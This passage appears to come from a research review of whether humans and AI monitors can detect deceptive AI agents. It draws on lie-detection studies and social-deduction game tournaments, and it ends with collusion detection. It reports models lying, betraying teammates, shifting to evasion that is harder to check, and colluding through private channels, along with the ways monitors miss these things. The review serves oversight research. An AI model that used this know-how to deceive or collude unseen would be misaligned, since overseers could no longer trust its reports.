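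Levine also suggests that accuracy is so consistently just above 50% because a few people are terrible liars who usually give themselves away, while most people lie well enough that their manner reveals almost nothing. If half the statements were lies, one lie in six were obvious to everybody, and judges guessed at random on all the remaining statements, they would be right about 54% of the time. In that case, even an attentive judge would be unable to detect most successful lies.

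### Stakes and evidence

Some critics object that the liars in these experiments have little to lose. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that when the stakes are high, a liar's real feelings show in brief facial expressions and other behaviour. If he is right, laboratory studies would underestimate how well people detect serious lies.

Bond and DePaulo found that speakers who were motivated to be believed looked more deceptive. But they suspect this also happens to honest speakers, because someone worried about being believed can look like the popular image of a guilty liar. If so, high stakes could make judges more suspicious without making them more accurate. Markowitz and Levine (2026) write in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* that deception researchers now consider leakage, such as revealing facial expressions, a poor guide to lying. In any case, an overseer reading text cannot see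 facial expressions.

A better objection is that the experiments exclude outside evidence. Levine agrees that people catch most lies in everyday life by finding something that contradicts the story or because the liar confesses, usually some time later. Knowing the context and asking the right questions also help. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) mentions a set of interviews in which people judged honesty correctly more than 70% of the time.

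The 54% figure therefore describes an overseer who has only the agent's message. An overseer who can also read the log should do better, if the log covers the disputed point. Interviewing the agent may not be enough. Levine reports that people tend to believe someone more when they see that person questioned, but don't get better at telling lies from truths unless the questions are well chosen.

### When people play each other

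Games between people are in some ways less artificial than laboratory studies, because the players choose their own lies and want to win. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020) uses Diplomacy, a game in which a player may have to keep an ally's trust until betraying them. Senders marked which of their messages were lies, and receivers marked which messages they suspected.

The players' own labels record what the speaker intended and what the listener believed about the same message. Researchers can therefore count successful lies separately from honest messages that aroused suspicion, which they can't do with votes in Werewolf. The players also dealt with each other repeatedly, unlike the strangers in most laboratory studies. However, the labels have the same weaknesses as other self-reports.

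In *Finding deceivers in social context with large language models and how to find them*, Yoo and Kim (2024) gave language models transcripts of Mafia games played by people and asked which players were the mafiosi. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) report in *Hidden in Plain Text* that these models did significantly better than chance and improved as they read more of the game.

Kao and colleagues repeated this kind of test with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 28 games between people. The model named two suspects after each day of play. At least one was a mafioso 58.6% of the time, compared with 40.3% for random guesses, and both were mafiosi 12.6% of the time, compared with 2.6% for random guesses. So the transcripts contained some useful information, but a village that relied on this model would have accused many innocent people.

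Naming a suspect is easier than judging individual remarks, because votes and accusations from a whole game can point to the same person. In Kang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, a later model, had to judge whether each remark was true or false, and it did no better than guessing.

### AI judges of human honesty

If people are poor judges of lies, a developer might prefer to use a model. Early chatbots judged statements to be true even more often than people did. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged 59% to 64% of statements to be true, while the models judged 67% to 99% true.

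*Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) tested eight models, including some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models judged statements to be true less often than the other models did, but still more often than people do. Several advanced models, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1, were good at recognising truths but poor at recognising lies.

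The same model can judge most people honest in one setting and most people liars in another. In their 2025 paper, Markowitz and Levine ran 12 experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model that is now well out of date. When people talked about their friends, the model judged 71.7% of them honest and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. When people were questioned about cheating, it judged more than three quarters of them to be liars.

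*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one experiment the model was right about 85.8% of the lies and 19.5% of the truths. With equal numbers of each, it would be right 52.7% of the time, so the first figure alone could make it seem much better at telling lies from truths than it was.

When the share of liars was realistic, the model was right only 15.9% of the time on interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy. Presumably most of those interviewees were honest and the model classified them as liars.

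In their 2026 study, Markowitz and Levine tried to improve AI judges by teaching them theories of deception. They gave four models the main principles of one of seven theories and asked them to judge 700 statements, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews about cheating. In half the runs, the models also received relevant passages from the research on that theory. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3, which were old by then, and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

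Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6% of the time, almost exactly the human average. The extra passages made no difference to accuracy. The choice of theory made a modest difference, with averages between 50.9% and 58.8%, but it had an enormous effect on how trusting the models were. With truth-default theory they judged 88.1% of statements to be true. With the verifiability approach, which holds that liars avoid details that somebody could check, they judged only 32.2% to be true. (Levine, who devised truth-default theory, took no part in building the systems or analysing the results.)

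On one set of cheating interviews, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory. Most of this difference may come from bias rather than skill. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of lies and truths but used every available case when a dataset was small, so this set may have been unbalanced. If most of the interviewees were honest, a model that usually answered "truth" would do well and one that usually answered "lie" would do badly, even if neither could tell the two apart.

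A developer could make the same mistake when choosing instructions for an AI overseer. If most of the test cases are honest, the instructions that make the model most likely to judge a case honest will tend to score highest.

### Are machines better liars?

Kao and colleagues also asked whether language models are harder to catch than people. They ran 35 games of Mafia in which GPT-4o played all ten parts, including two mafiosi. To imitate a live chat, they let each player decide at every step whether to speak or wait. GPT-4 Turbo then read these transcripts with the roles removed, as it had read the human ones.

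| Result | GPT-4o games | Guessing | Human games | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named at least one mafioso | 52.3% | 37.8% | 58.6% | 40.3% |
| Named both mafiosi | 8.1% | 2.2% | 12.6% | 2.6% |

The detector did worse on the models' games, but this evidence is too weak to support Kao and colleagues' conclusion that language models deceive better than people. The gap in the first row is 6.3 percentage points, and 2.5 of those arise because the human games had slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. The paper reports no significance test. Even if each transcript were a separate game, a gap this large would appear by chance more than a third of the time. The real uncertainty is greater because the same games appear up to four times, once for each day.

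Kao and colleagues say the result holds regardless of the day, but their figures for day four show the opposite. By then the detector had found at least one mafioso in seven of nine GPT-4o games (78%) and in five of eight human games (63%). The number of games is very small, but these figures don't support the claim.

The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. People wrote about 73 messages per game, averaging six words each, while GPT-4o wrote about 269 messages averaging 110 words. A human game is about 430 words long, and a GPT-4o game is nearly 30,000, which takes about two hours to read.

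The researchers thought this length had not overwhelmed the detector, because it got better as it read more days. But anyone who knows the rules should get better with each day, even without following the conversation. The mafiosi kill one innocent player every night, and the detector could see who had died. A random pair from all ten players includes at least one mafioso 37.8% of the time. After two nights, eight suspects are left and the figure rises to 46.4%.

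By the fourth day, the chance of catching a mafioso by guessing is higher still. The players have voted out three people and the mafiosi have killed three, leaving four. The game would already be over if both mafiosi or neither were among those four, so exactly one of the three voted-out players was a mafioso. Naming two of those three at random would catch him two times out of three. The detector's improvement therefore doesn't show that it could cope with the long transcripts.

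Alternatively, GPT-4o's innocent players may have looked unusually suspicious. The detector once flagged a bystander as mafia for subtly suggesting that other players were steering the conversation, because it classed such hints as typical mafia behaviour. If copies of one model all talk in the same careful, analytical way, the mafiosi will blend in even if they aren't especially good at lying.

### What a model detector can show about people

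Even if a larger and cleaner experiment found that GPT-4 Turbo had more trouble with machine liars than with human ones, that would not show that people do too. A detector's success shows that the text contains a usable clue, but people might not notice it, and a better reader might find clues that the detector missed. To judge which liars are harder for human overseers to catch, researchers would need some evidence that people and the detector find the same transcripts hard. Kao and colleagues had no human readers, so their study does not provide that evidence.

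People and models can reach similar verdicts. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), people agreed with 94% of the deception labels that an AI monitor gave to models' answers, after the researchers set aside the unclear cases. But nobody had an independent record of which answers were deceptive, so the people and the monitor could have made the same mistakes.

### People questioning machines

In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tested visitors to an Italian science festival, who played detective and questioned two copies of GPT-4.1. In one story, one of the two chatbots running the festival's email account had sent an offensive message. The innocent chatbot always had to tell the truth, but the guilty one could lie at any point. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before deciding which to shut off.

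They chose correctly in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%. Bond and DePaulo's 54% is for judging one speaker alone, which is harder than choosing between two. Their d′ predicts about 57% for a choice between two speakers. The close match is partly luck, since with 415 games the true figure could easily be from 52% to 61%. Still, the result gives no sign that this model was harder to catch than the human liars in earlier studies.

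A simple statistical classifier did much better on the same games. It compared the two chatbots' answers by length and by how often they hedged, trailed off or asked a question back, and found the liar 75.6% of the time. The deceptive chatbot hedged in 29.8% of its answers, compared with 16.6% for the truthful one, and asked the detective three times as many questions. Even a rule that always picked the chatbot that wrote fewer words as the liar was right in 60.8% of games.

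This is good evidence that people can miss clues that a program finds, so a detector's score doesn't show how well people would do. It is weaker evidence that programs are better judges in general. The classifier was trained on hundreds of labeled games, all with the same model and the same three stories, while the visitors had no practice. A different model, or the same model with different instructions, might not hedge when it lies. In Cui and colleagues' study of Chinese Werewolf, one apparent sign of deception depended almost entirely on a single common word.

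The players' methods didn't help much. Those who used all eight questions were right 56.4% of the time, about the same as everyone else. Players who asked about specific facts, such as times and access logs, did no better than those who didn't, perhaps because both chatbots knew the facts of the case. Players who accused a chatbot outright were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest. That difference is of borderline statistical significance, and it may only reflect people making accusations when they are stuck.

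Candussio and colleagues did not tell any players to watch for hedging and returned questions. Telling them would be a useful next experiment, since it would show whether people miss these clues only because they don't know to look for them.

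## Whether models improve faster at deceiving or at detecting

New models are likely to be better than old ones at both deceiving and detecting, so an overseer's chances depend on which skill improves faster. Suppose an overseer and a deceiver have the same general ability in every generation of models, and the overseer wins half the time at first. If the deceiver gains 80 Elo points per generation and the overseer gains 50, the overseer is 150 points behind after five generations and wins about 30% of the time. After ten generations it wins about 15%. If the gains were reversed, the overseer would win about 70% of the time after five generations and 85% after ten.

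A lead in detection would also let developers use an older model as the overseer, which they may have tested more thoroughly than a new one.

### The Among Us tournament

The most discouraging evidence comes from Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, who ran 2,054 games of Among Us with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, and the software assigned models to the seats at random. The players received the rules but no examples of deception or suggestions for how to deceive. Each model's deception rating came from its results as an impostor, and its detection rating came from its results as a crewmate.

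Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers had trained by reinforcement learning on tasks, had much higher deception ratings than other models. As crewmates, they did about as well as smaller models and models without this training. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso drew a line through the average of the deception and detection ratings to show where a model would be equally far above average in both. Most of the models trained by reinforcement learning fell on the deception side of the line. The researchers concluded that frontier models were getting better at deception but not at detection.

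The same pattern appeared in 400 games between Llama 3.3 and Phi-4. Llama, which is several times larger, won more often as the impostors, and Phi won more often as the crewmates. This is weak support, because the models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides size.

### Why other games point the other way

Two studies described earlier found the opposite. Engels and colleagues found that models' ratings as villagers in Mafia rose faster with general ability than their ratings as the mafioso. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor found that larger models were better at detecting deception but not at deceiving. The three studies differed in several ways.

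| | Among Us tournament | Mafia | AmongUs-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting team | Mixed models | Copies of one model | Copies of one model |
| How that team wins | Ejecting impostors or finishing chores | Eliminating the mafioso | Ejecting impostors or finishing chores |
| Measure of detection | Games won | Games won | Accuracy of stated beliefs |
| Measure of ability | Reasoning training | Chatbot Arena rating | Number of parameters |
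| Skill that improved more | Deception | Detection | Detection |

Team size may explain much of the gap between gains in deception and gains in detection. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and one model is 100 points better than the rest in both roles. It would make a team of two impostors 50 points stronger, but a team of five crewmates only 20 points stronger. The tournament rated each model by its team's results, so this model would appear about 50 points better at deception and 20 points better at detection. Models could therefore have improved equally at both skills and still have shown much smaller gains in detection.

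This problem should not arise when copies of one model fill all the seats on a side. The 400 games between Llama and Phi seem to have been set up this way, and the larger model still did worse as the crewmates, so mixed teams are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Crewmates can also win by finishing their chores, so a crewmate's rating partly measures how efficiently it does them. If chores decide many games, better detection will do little to raise the rating. The deception ratings have a similar weakness, since impostors' success in AmongUs-X barely correlated with how well they changed other players' minds. The reasoning models may have improved at planning murders rather than at lying.

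The choice of general-ability scale is harder to assess. Stretching or shrinking the scale would change both slopes in proportion, so the same skill would still improve faster. But switching to another scale can change which skill improves faster, because the two scales may rank the models differently. Suppose a reasoning model is a better impostor than an ordinary model, but visitors to Chatbot Arena like it no better. Engels and colleagues' method would treat the two models as equally capable, so the reasoning model's extra skill would look like random variation. In the Among Us tournament, the same extra skill would be evidence that reasoning models are better at deception.

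Most of these explanations remain untested. None of the three studies compared mixed teams with uniform ones, or rated crewmates only on games decided by vote. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso released summaries of all 2,054 games, so another researcher may be able to check the effect of the chores without rerunning the tournament. Mirakhor varied the number of players, but those results show how much team size affects who wins, not which skill improves faster.

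Of the factors that might explain which skill improves faster, the task is the best tested. Engels and colleagues used the same 14 models and the same measure in all their games, yet detection improved faster in Mafia and deception improved faster in Backdoor Code. The evidence therefore does not support a general rule either way. Overseers may be falling behind deceptive models when reviewing code, even if they are gaining on them when judging conversations.

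### What newer tournaments can show

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, added Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026. The announcement, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places. They could notice, for example, when a player's votes did not match the player's public statements.

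Kelly presents Werewolf as a way to test detection and deception together, because a good player has to succeed as both a villager and a werewolf. But the leaderboard gives each model a single "Equilibrium Rating", so two models could have the same rating even if one was much better as a villager and the other as a werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculate separate estimates for each role. These are better suited to testing whether models improve faster at deceiving or at detecting, particularly if someone compares successive models from one developer.

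Even a villager's rating can reflect things other than detection. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played against itself, the Doctor routinely protected a player who had claimed to be the Seer. A model that learns this routine will climb the rankings without getting better at recognising lies.

Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* publishes separate Werewolf ratings for wolves and villagers. It covers seven models, and each pair played ten matches, so each model played 60. If a model played as a wolf in 30 matches and won 15, its true win rate as a wolf could easily be 18 percentage points higher or lower. Only a very large difference between skill at deceiving and skill at detecting would show up in so few games.

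For any claim about how skills change from one model to another, the sample size is the number of models, so running more games does not make up for having few models to compare. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games of a four-player word game. Three players receive the same word and the fourth receives a related one, and after everyone has described their word they vote on who the odd one out is. Across nine models, those that identified the impostor more accurately tended to have better results (a correlation of 0.61), but with so few models Fu could not rule out chance (p = 0.17).

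### Whether the two skills can come apart

If detection and deception always improved together, a developer who trained a better overseer would also be training a better deceiver. The two skills may be linked, because a good way to recognise a lie is to imagine what a liar would want the listener to believe. But they may overlap only partly, since the listener also needs to weigh evidence, while the liar needs to invent a story and keep to it.

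Carrot-Parsnip is a five-player game that consists almost entirely of conversation. One player is the Parsnip, and the other four, the Carrots, do not know who it is. The players talk for three rounds and then vote once. Eliminating someone takes at least three votes. If the Carrots agreed to eliminate someone at random, they would catch the Parsnip 20% of the time.

In a 250-game tournament between five inexpensive models, Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, caught the Parsnip in 78% of its games as the Carrots. The other four models caught it in 22% to 32% of theirs. As the Parsnip, Grok won 64% of its games, while the others won between 50% and 76%. (The published table gives these figures with the two roles reversed. That is almost certainly a slip, because it contradicts the accompanying discussion, and because GPT-4o mini had caught the Parsnip in only 25% of an earlier 250 games against itself.)

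So a model can be much better than its rivals at detection without being much better at deception. But since the Carrots in these games were all copies of Grok, they might have been voting out whoever sounded different. To test this, the game's designer had four copies of Grok play with Claude Haiku 3, an old and fairly weak Anthropic model. The players were told there was a 50% chance that the game had no Parsnip. The Groks eliminated Haiku in 23 of 50 games when it was the Parsnip and in 5 of 50 when it was an honest Carrot. They had some bias against the outsider, but they were mostly responding to what it did as the Parsnip.

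Grok did much worse against a stronger opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won its first ten games as the Parsnip against Grok. When Sonnet played against copies of itself, the Carrots caught the Parsnip in three of nine games. These samples are tiny, but they fit the worry that a detector needs to be nearly as capable as the deceiver.

### Training only the detector

Comparing existing models cannot show what would happen if a developer trained one to detect deception. In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, for this task. They used a simplified version of Avalon with three good players, two evil players and no special roles. One of the good players, the Investigator, has to name the two evil players.

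The researchers built 250 games. A program decided the roles, teams, votes and mission results in advance. Language models then wrote nearly all the dialogue, with each speaker assigned one of 37 tactics, such as cherry-picking or reversing an accusation. Other models wrote the Investigator's reasoning, including how suspicious each player was and what a strong suspect seemed to want the Investigator to believe.

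Qwen first learned to imitate this reasoning on 225 of the games, then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for naming the right players and for being more suspicious of evil players than good ones. The best version also learned to identify each speaker's tactic. On the remaining 25 games, it named exactly the two evil players 72% of the time. The untrained model did so 24% of the time with one set of instructions and 48% with another. Picking two of the four suspects at random would be right 17% of the time.

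The 72% is 18 of 25 games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 16, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 12. Scoring 72% is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model, but with so few games its true success rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 86%. The researchers also trained this version only once. A version that did not learn the tactics averaged 64% across three training runs.

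Unlike the others, the trained model had also practised on games from the same program, with dialogue by the same writers, so it may have learned how those writers portray evil players. It may also have learned from how the program chose its teams. Saad and colleagues argue that the dialogue supplies most of the evidence, because the mission results alone prove who is evil in only 12 of the 250 games. But mission results can make it very likely that a particular pair of players is evil without proving it.

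Twenty games between people are a harder test. The best version from the first test named exactly the right pair in 35% of them, compared with 20% for the untrained model with the same instructions and 40% for the untrained model with the other instructions.

Every trained version did improve on a more forgiving measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of accused players who are evil, with recall, the share of evil players who are accused:

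F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Average F1 across all rounds of the human games rose from 0.43 or 0.46 before training to between 0.53 and 0.60 after it, mainly because recall increased. A detector can raise its F1 by accusing more people. For example, naming only one of the two evil players gives an F1 of 0.67, while naming both and an innocent player gives 0.80. Accusing more people may be worthwhile in a game where two of the five suspects are evil, but it would be much less useful to an overseer whose agents are nearly all honest.

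Saad and colleagues argue that their training does not teach deception, because the reasoning is always from the Investigator's side and never involves planning a lie. But they acknowledge that a model could learn to imitate the deceptive remarks in the dialogue, which are labeled by tactic. A direct test would be to have the trained detector play an evil role and see whether it won more often than it did before training.

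### Rewarding each skill separately

One of the two skills might also be easier for a model to learn. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained several small models, most with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They first rewarded a model only when its side won, and the results were erratic. In Werewolf, for example, where an average reward of 1 would mean winning every game, the average reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38.

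Rewarding a player only for winning is a poor way to train it, because a win also rewards its mistakes and a loss also penalises its good guesses. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave separate rewards for "social reading", which includes working out other players' hidden roles, and "social influence", which means changing other players' decisions.

Reading improved in every model. In Avalon, accuracy at identifying who was good and who was evil rose by between 6 and 23 percentage points across four models. In Werewolf, accuracy at identifying the wolves rose by between 9 and 21 points across five. (The paper describes a fifth Avalon curve, for a DeepSeek model, as a placeholder for a run that had not finished.)

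To test influence, the researchers used the Minion, a character in One Night Werewolf who knows who the werewolf is and wants to protect them. The Minion was rewarded when other players voted for an innocent person it had chosen. The share of votes for that person rose by 28.7 percentage points for one model but by 2.1 for another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models learn to influence other players less reliably than they learn to read them.

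The other test of influence does not fit that conclusion very well. In Avalon, a model made one statement before the group voted on a proposed team, and earned a reward if the vote went in its favor. All five models improved, by between 10.6 and 21.3 points, making the gains about as consistent as those in reading. Steering votes away from a werewolf may be difficult for some models even if influence in general is not difficult to learn.

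Honest players use influence too, for example to persuade the group to reject a dangerous team, so influence is not the same as deception. In Werewolf, telling models to plan how to influence the other players usually helped them win on the good side. Four of the five models won more often, by 2 to 9 percentage points, but an untrained Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. All five did best when the researchers also told them to keep track of whom they suspected, which raised Qwen3-4B's win rate to 34%.

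Similarly, a player on the evil side may need to detect rather than deceive. When Zhang and colleagues trained each model in a single Avalon role and rewarded only wins, the Assassin was the only one of four roles to improve clearly. The Assassin is an evil player who can win at the end of the game by identifying which good player is Merlin. During training, it said less and less in the discussions and concentrated on this final guess. Rating models by side would count its progress as better deception, although it had mainly improved at detection.

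### Which side gains from training on wins

Rewarding a model only for winning worked much better in another experiment. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, including a version of Werewolf. The model first learned to imitate moves that stronger models had made in games they won. It then played one seat at a time, alongside fixed copies of its earlier self, against Google's Gemma-3-27B. It earned a reward when its side won, and no AI judge assessed what it said.

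Against Gemma, the model won 33% of games before training, 57% after imitation and 81% after reinforcement learning. On three hidden-role games it had not practised, its win rate went from 39% to 40% and then to 54%. These figures combine the detecting side, which must find the hidden players, with the deceiving side, which must stay hidden. The next table separates the two sides across all six games and includes games against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had never faced in training.

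| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Detecting, against the new opponent | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Deceiving, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Deceiving, against the new opponent | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Against Gemma, reinforcement learning helped the deceiving side slightly more than the detecting side (22.5 points compared with 16.7). Against the new opponent, the detecting side kept almost all of its gain, but reinforcement learning did not help the deceiving side. He et al. suggest that the model had learned to deceive Gemma in particular.

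This is encouraging for overseers, since it suggests that skill at detection is more general than skill at deception. But a model that learns to mislead its overseer during training practises against that same overseer, so the comparable result is the one against Gemma. The researchers also suggest that training against a wider range of opponents might produce deception that carries over. The comparison also comes from the best stage of a single training run. When the researchers repeated the run, the model won only 38.1% of the unpractised games after the same amount of training.

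The detecting side found the hidden players more often, which is better evidence of improved detection than its wins. Reinforcement learning raised the share of its votes that landed on a hidden player from 63% to 82% in the games it had practised, and from 47% to 64% in the others. But some of this improvement came from better teamwork. In Werewolf, villagers can find a werewolf by listening to their Seer, even if they don't notice any lies. After training, Seers revealed what they had learned 63% of the time, up from 35%, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, also up from 35%.

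Carrot-Parsnip's designer also checked whether the detectors, who were all copies of the trained model, were voting out whoever did not sound like them. At one stage of training, 39% of the detectors' remarks nearly repeated something a teammate had said, which would make an outsider easy to spot. This can't fully explain their accuracy, because copying by the two sides together later fell by almost half while votes on the hidden players remained just as accurate. Adding an honest outsider to the team would show how much sounding different mattered.

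Training also changed how the model deceived. After reinforcement learning, hidden players accused someone they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches, up from 22% after imitation. The share of speeches containing a statement they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned these labels, and the researchers did not have people check them. An accusation is much safer than a false alibi because the game's log can disprove an alibi but not a claim to find someone suspicious.

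The same change appeared outside the games. He and colleagues tested the model on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an AI assistant has a reason to hide bad news. After the longest training, the model lied outright in 31% of conversations, down from 47% after imitation training, but it concealed or evaded the truth in 45%, up from 27%. It was deceptive about as often as before (76% of conversations, compared with 74%), but in ways an overseer would find harder to check.

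The model had practised both detecting and deceiving, so this experiment cannot show whether practising detection alone would have had the same effect. A good way to find out would be to train one copy only to detect and another only to deceive, then test each in both roles.

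## Detecting secret coalitions

Checking statements against the facts one at a time can expose a lie, but not a secret coalition, because each of the coalition's messages may be true and harmless. Suppose a code reviewer has secretly agreed to report no problems in its partner's work. It writes "No issues found," just as an honest reviewer would about sound code. An overseer could notice the agreement only by comparing how the reviewer treats this partner with how it treats everyone else.

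Even then, chance can produce a pattern that looks like collusion. Suppose ten honest agents each review 40 pieces of work by each of the other nine, and approve 90% of what they see. The chance that a particular reviewer approves all 40 pieces by a particular colleague is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. But because there are 90 pairings of reviewer and author, the chance that at least one has a perfect approval record is about 74%.

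Secret coalitions are harder to detect in larger teams because there are more possible groups to check. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and ten agents can form 1,013. An overseer who checks every possible group for odd behaviour will find some that look odd only by chance.

### Teamwork or collusion?

Many signs of a secret coalition are also signs of good teamwork. Honest colleagues talk privately, divide up work and back each other's proposals. In He and colleagues' experiment, training made villagers vote unanimously more often, partly because their Seers shared more information. An observer who did not know the roles might have mistaken the villagers for a secret coalition.

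Collusion differs from teamwork in being secret and harmful. Both qualities are hard to measure, so researchers use simpler definitions. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) counts a group as colluding if its members have communicated, even indirectly, and all take a harmful action. An outside party, such as the system's operator, decides which actions are harmful.

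This working definition does not require secrecy, bad intent, or proof that the communication caused the harm, which makes collusion much easier to label. But it would also cover two agents that discussed something unrelated and later made the same harmful mistake independently.

### Signs of a coming betrayal

Diplomacy gives an unusually clear record of who is allied with whom, because one player can order an army to support another player's attack. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) used these orders to find alliances in 249 online games with 145,000 messages. Two players counted as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other over at least three seasons (the game's turns). A friendship counted as betrayed if it ended with at least two hostile acts, such as invasions.

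New alliances are more fragile than old ones. Among pairs who had been friends for two seasons, 35% of friendships ended, compared with 23% among pairs who had helped each other for ten or more. To stop a classifier from relying on the length of a friendship, the researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game.

They then looked only at messages sent while the victim still trusted the betrayer. In one exchange, Germany proposed a joint campaign, and Austria warmly accepted and thanked Germany, then invaded. Austria's reply read like a normal message between allies. On average, though, eventual betrayers expressed more positive feeling than players in lasting friendships, and talked less about future plans than their victims did.

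These signs were weak. A classifier that used them correctly judged whether a season came from a doomed friendship 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. Predicting the timing was also difficult, as only 14% of the seasons came immediately before the break. The classifier's F1 was 0.31, while flagging every season would have scored about 0.25. Of its false alarms, 39% were only slightly early, falling within two seasons of the last friendly act.

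Niculae and colleagues say that their classifier outperformed the players, who had foreseen none of these betrayals. That comparison is unfair to the players because the researchers had in effect selected people who were fooled. Someone who saw a betrayal coming would probably have struck first or stopped helping. The researchers are more convincing when they explain that they did not expect high accuracy because few betrayals would succeed if players could reliably foresee them.

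Support orders are good evidence of an alliance because they actually help the other player. In games with hidden teams, though, players sometimes have a reason to act against a teammate.

### A sacrificed teammate

Blood on the Clocktower resembles Werewolf, but every role has its own power or handicap. The Demon leads the evil team and kills someone each night, and the good team must vote to execute the Demon. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had language models play 386 games of it. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the whole evil team and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 played the whole good team (Patel, 2026, *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*).

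The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who receives information about who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even if he is dead. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him. Harper did, and the good players executed Alex.

The Undertaker, a good player, then used a genuine power to learn Alex's role and truthfully announced that Alex had been the Baron. The Undertaker concluded that Harper's information must have been real. Harper became the most trusted player in the game and kept killing good players until the evil team won.

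The evidence that misled the group was true. Harper had correctly accused an evil player, and the Undertaker had honestly confirmed it. Harper lied only about where the information came from. The good players took the accurate accusation as proof that Harper was the Investigator, although the Demon also knows who the evil players are.

How much the Undertaker's report should have counted depends on how often a Demon would expose a teammate. Suppose the players had first given Harper a 50% chance of being honest, and a real Investigator would expose an evil player 80% of the time. If they thought a Demon would do so only 5% of the time, the report would raise Harper's chance of being honest to

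0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05) = 94%.

If Demons actually did it 60% of the time, the report would raise that chance to only 57%. A Demon has more reason to expose an expendable teammate, and Alex was expendable because he had already become nearly as useful dead as alive.

Each night that Harper survived should also have made the good players a little more suspicious, because a Demon has good reason to kill an Investigator whom everyone trusts.

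Votes can mislead in the same way. In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon and were about to execute him. One of his teammates had a power that would make her the new Demon if he died, so she joined in and urged the others to execute him.

She added that if the game continued afterwards, they should execute the Saint next. The Saint was a good player whose execution would make the evil team win. The Saint accepted the proposal, which sounded reasonable because the game normally ends when the Demon dies. An observer who sorted the players by their votes would have put her on the good team.

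Patel chose these games because they were impressive, so they show what the models can do rather than how often they do it. His ratings suggest rapid improvement. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A gap of that size corresponds to winning about 92% of games.

The gap reflects overall success at the game, so it does not show whether models improved more at conspiring or at uncovering conspiracies. Each team consisted of copies of one model. Copies may anticipate each other's plans more easily than models from different companies would, which would help the evil team, but the copies on the good team may all be fooled by the same accusation.

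### What a coalition gains

An overseer can also check whether a group's decisions benefit it at other agents' expense. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents shared tasks such as scheduling meetings, dividing up software jobs and transferring hospital patients. The agents discussed the task, then each made choices. A formula gave every agent a reward, and the team's goal was to maximize the total.

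Because the rules were explicit, the researchers could calculate what each agent would have received if it had chosen differently. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have had, given everyone else's choices, minus the reward it actually got. They then calculated

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

For example, if two coalition members each have a regret of 1, and the other two agents have regrets of 2 and 4, the advantage is 3 − 1 = 2. The researchers also had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read the agents' messages and score them for collusion from 0 to 5.

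To see whether models would collude without being told to, Nakamura and colleagues gave two ordinary agents a private channel and compared the results with those of a group that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but the message score rose by at least a point in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their combined reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, and the message score rose by at least a point in 15.

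They conclude that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, often without obvious signs in their messages. These counts are weak evidence for that. If the channel made no difference, the advantage would still rise by chance in about half the models, and in 11 or more of the 19 about a third of the time. The evidence for an effect of the instruction is much stronger, since a count of 15 or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

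The gap between actions and messages also comes partly from the thresholds. Any increase in advantage counted, but the message score had to rise by a full point.

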